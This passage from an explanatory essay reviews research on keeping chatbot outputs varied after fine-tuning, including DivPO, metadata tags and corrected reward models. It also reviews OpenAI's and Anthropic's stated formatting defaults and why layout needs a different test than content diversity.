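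In the first experiment, a small Llama model invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After ordinary DPO on newly generated answers, the number of different names, cities and jobs averaged 8.5% of the number of valid answers. With DivPO it was 54.1%, more than six times as high, and quality was about the same. The 45.6% increase in diversity given in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points.

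The abstract's other headline result, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, is overstated because it was measured on lists of five keywords for a story. Quality was also 6.4% lower than with DPO. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full stories, the gains were much smaller.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
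| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, mild setting (10%) | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, medium setting (30%) | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, strong setting (50%) | 921 | 0.153 |

The percentage is how far below the best score an answer can fall and still count as good, measured as a share of the range of scores. At the setting that produced the 74.6% figure, the full stories used 15% more different words than those written with DPO, and their quality was 2.3% lower. This is a fairly good trade-off, though a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee different plots.

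Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, points out that Verbalized Sampling and DivPO work at different stages of making preference data. Verbalized Sampling can widen the pool of candidate answers, and DivPO selects from that pool, so a developer could use both.

Neither method prevents the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning. To avoid this loss, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on documents with short tags that described the content, such as the topic, location and people involved. The example answers used in fine-tuning had tags too, but the models learned only to write the answers, not to choose the tags. A model could therefore learn how an assistant writes while still choosing subjects as it had in its original training. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, which the user need not see, and then a story to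 match.

They measured variety in features of the stories such as location, genre and the main character's name. For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the average Shannon index was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after fine-tuning with the tags. The tags reversed about 85% of the drop in this model, and 73% and 56% in the two smaller models. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same with and without the tags (62.3% and 62.4%), and an AI judge found the stories written with tags more varied at a given level of quality.

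These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to make content so repetitive. But the method requires tags from the start of training. Adding them only during fine-tuning left variety close to the ordinary level, so a developer could not easily fix an existing model this way. The experiment also did not include preference tuning, and models this small write rather poor stories, such as one in which "the crime rate had soared, followed by a sudden, alarming decline" in medicine.

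### Why layout needs a different test

Almost all of these experiments measured content, such as names, plots and ideas. They count against the claim that optimisation must narrow a chatbot's ideas, but they provide little evidence about headings and bullets.

Users want a layout that suits the request, and the best one may be the same every time. More variety is therefore not the right goal for layout. For example, users don't need a chatbot to alternate between a paragraph and bullets when it explains how to freeze rice.

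The training remedies might not remove a template either. Ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 raised the share of bulleted answers about freezing rice from 30% to 99.5%. The share would still be 94% under Soft Preference Learning with twice the weight on variety. GX-Chen and colleagues' method would make plain and bulleted versions equally common only if both reached the threshold, and a reward model that gives plain text lower scores could keep the plain version below it.

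DivPO could in principle favor answers with unusual layouts, and Springer and colleagues' tags could describe form as well as content. But rewarding rare layouts could put tables where they don't belong, such as in condolence letters. Corrected reward models are more promising because they can remove the undeserved extra reward for bullets without rewarding novelty for its own sake.

Chatbots already adapt their layout to some extent, which weakens the premise that one form wins for most requests. In Qiu and colleagues' data, one answer contained a list and the other didn't about five times as often in random pairs of answers as in pairs from one model to the same request. The models therefore used lists for some requests and not others, though the data can't show whether they chose the right requests.

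### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Some formatting habits are company policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) made Markdown and "a chatty style with clarifying questions" the default for interactive use. If a developer turned off the interactive setting, the model was supposed to use minimal formatting and return only what was requested. This policy could help explain why chatbots ask so many questions even though Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred answers that did not end with one.

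In a later version of the document, OpenAI (2025) distinguished defaults that only an explicit instruction can override from guidelines that context can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. By the same principle, a request for a condolence letter would be enough to rule out bullets. OpenAI describes its formatting advice, which covers bullet points, code snippets and spoken conversation, as default guidance.

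Anthropic puts formatting defaults in Claude's system prompt, and it loosened the prompt's rule against bullets between 2025 and 2026. A company can revise a system prompt without retraining the model, but the model may not always follow the new version.

These documents record what the companies want, not whether their models comply. The most direct evidence of compliance comes from Freeburg's essays, where all twelve models followed an explicit ban on Markdown almost perfectly. The complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest that models are less reliable in everyday use.

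Neither kind of evidence shows whether a model chooses a suitable layout when the user doesn't mention one. Researchers could test this by collecting requests for which most readers agree whether a list or prose is better, then counting how often the model makes the same choice. They would also have to read the answers, because paragraphs without bullets can still read like a list.
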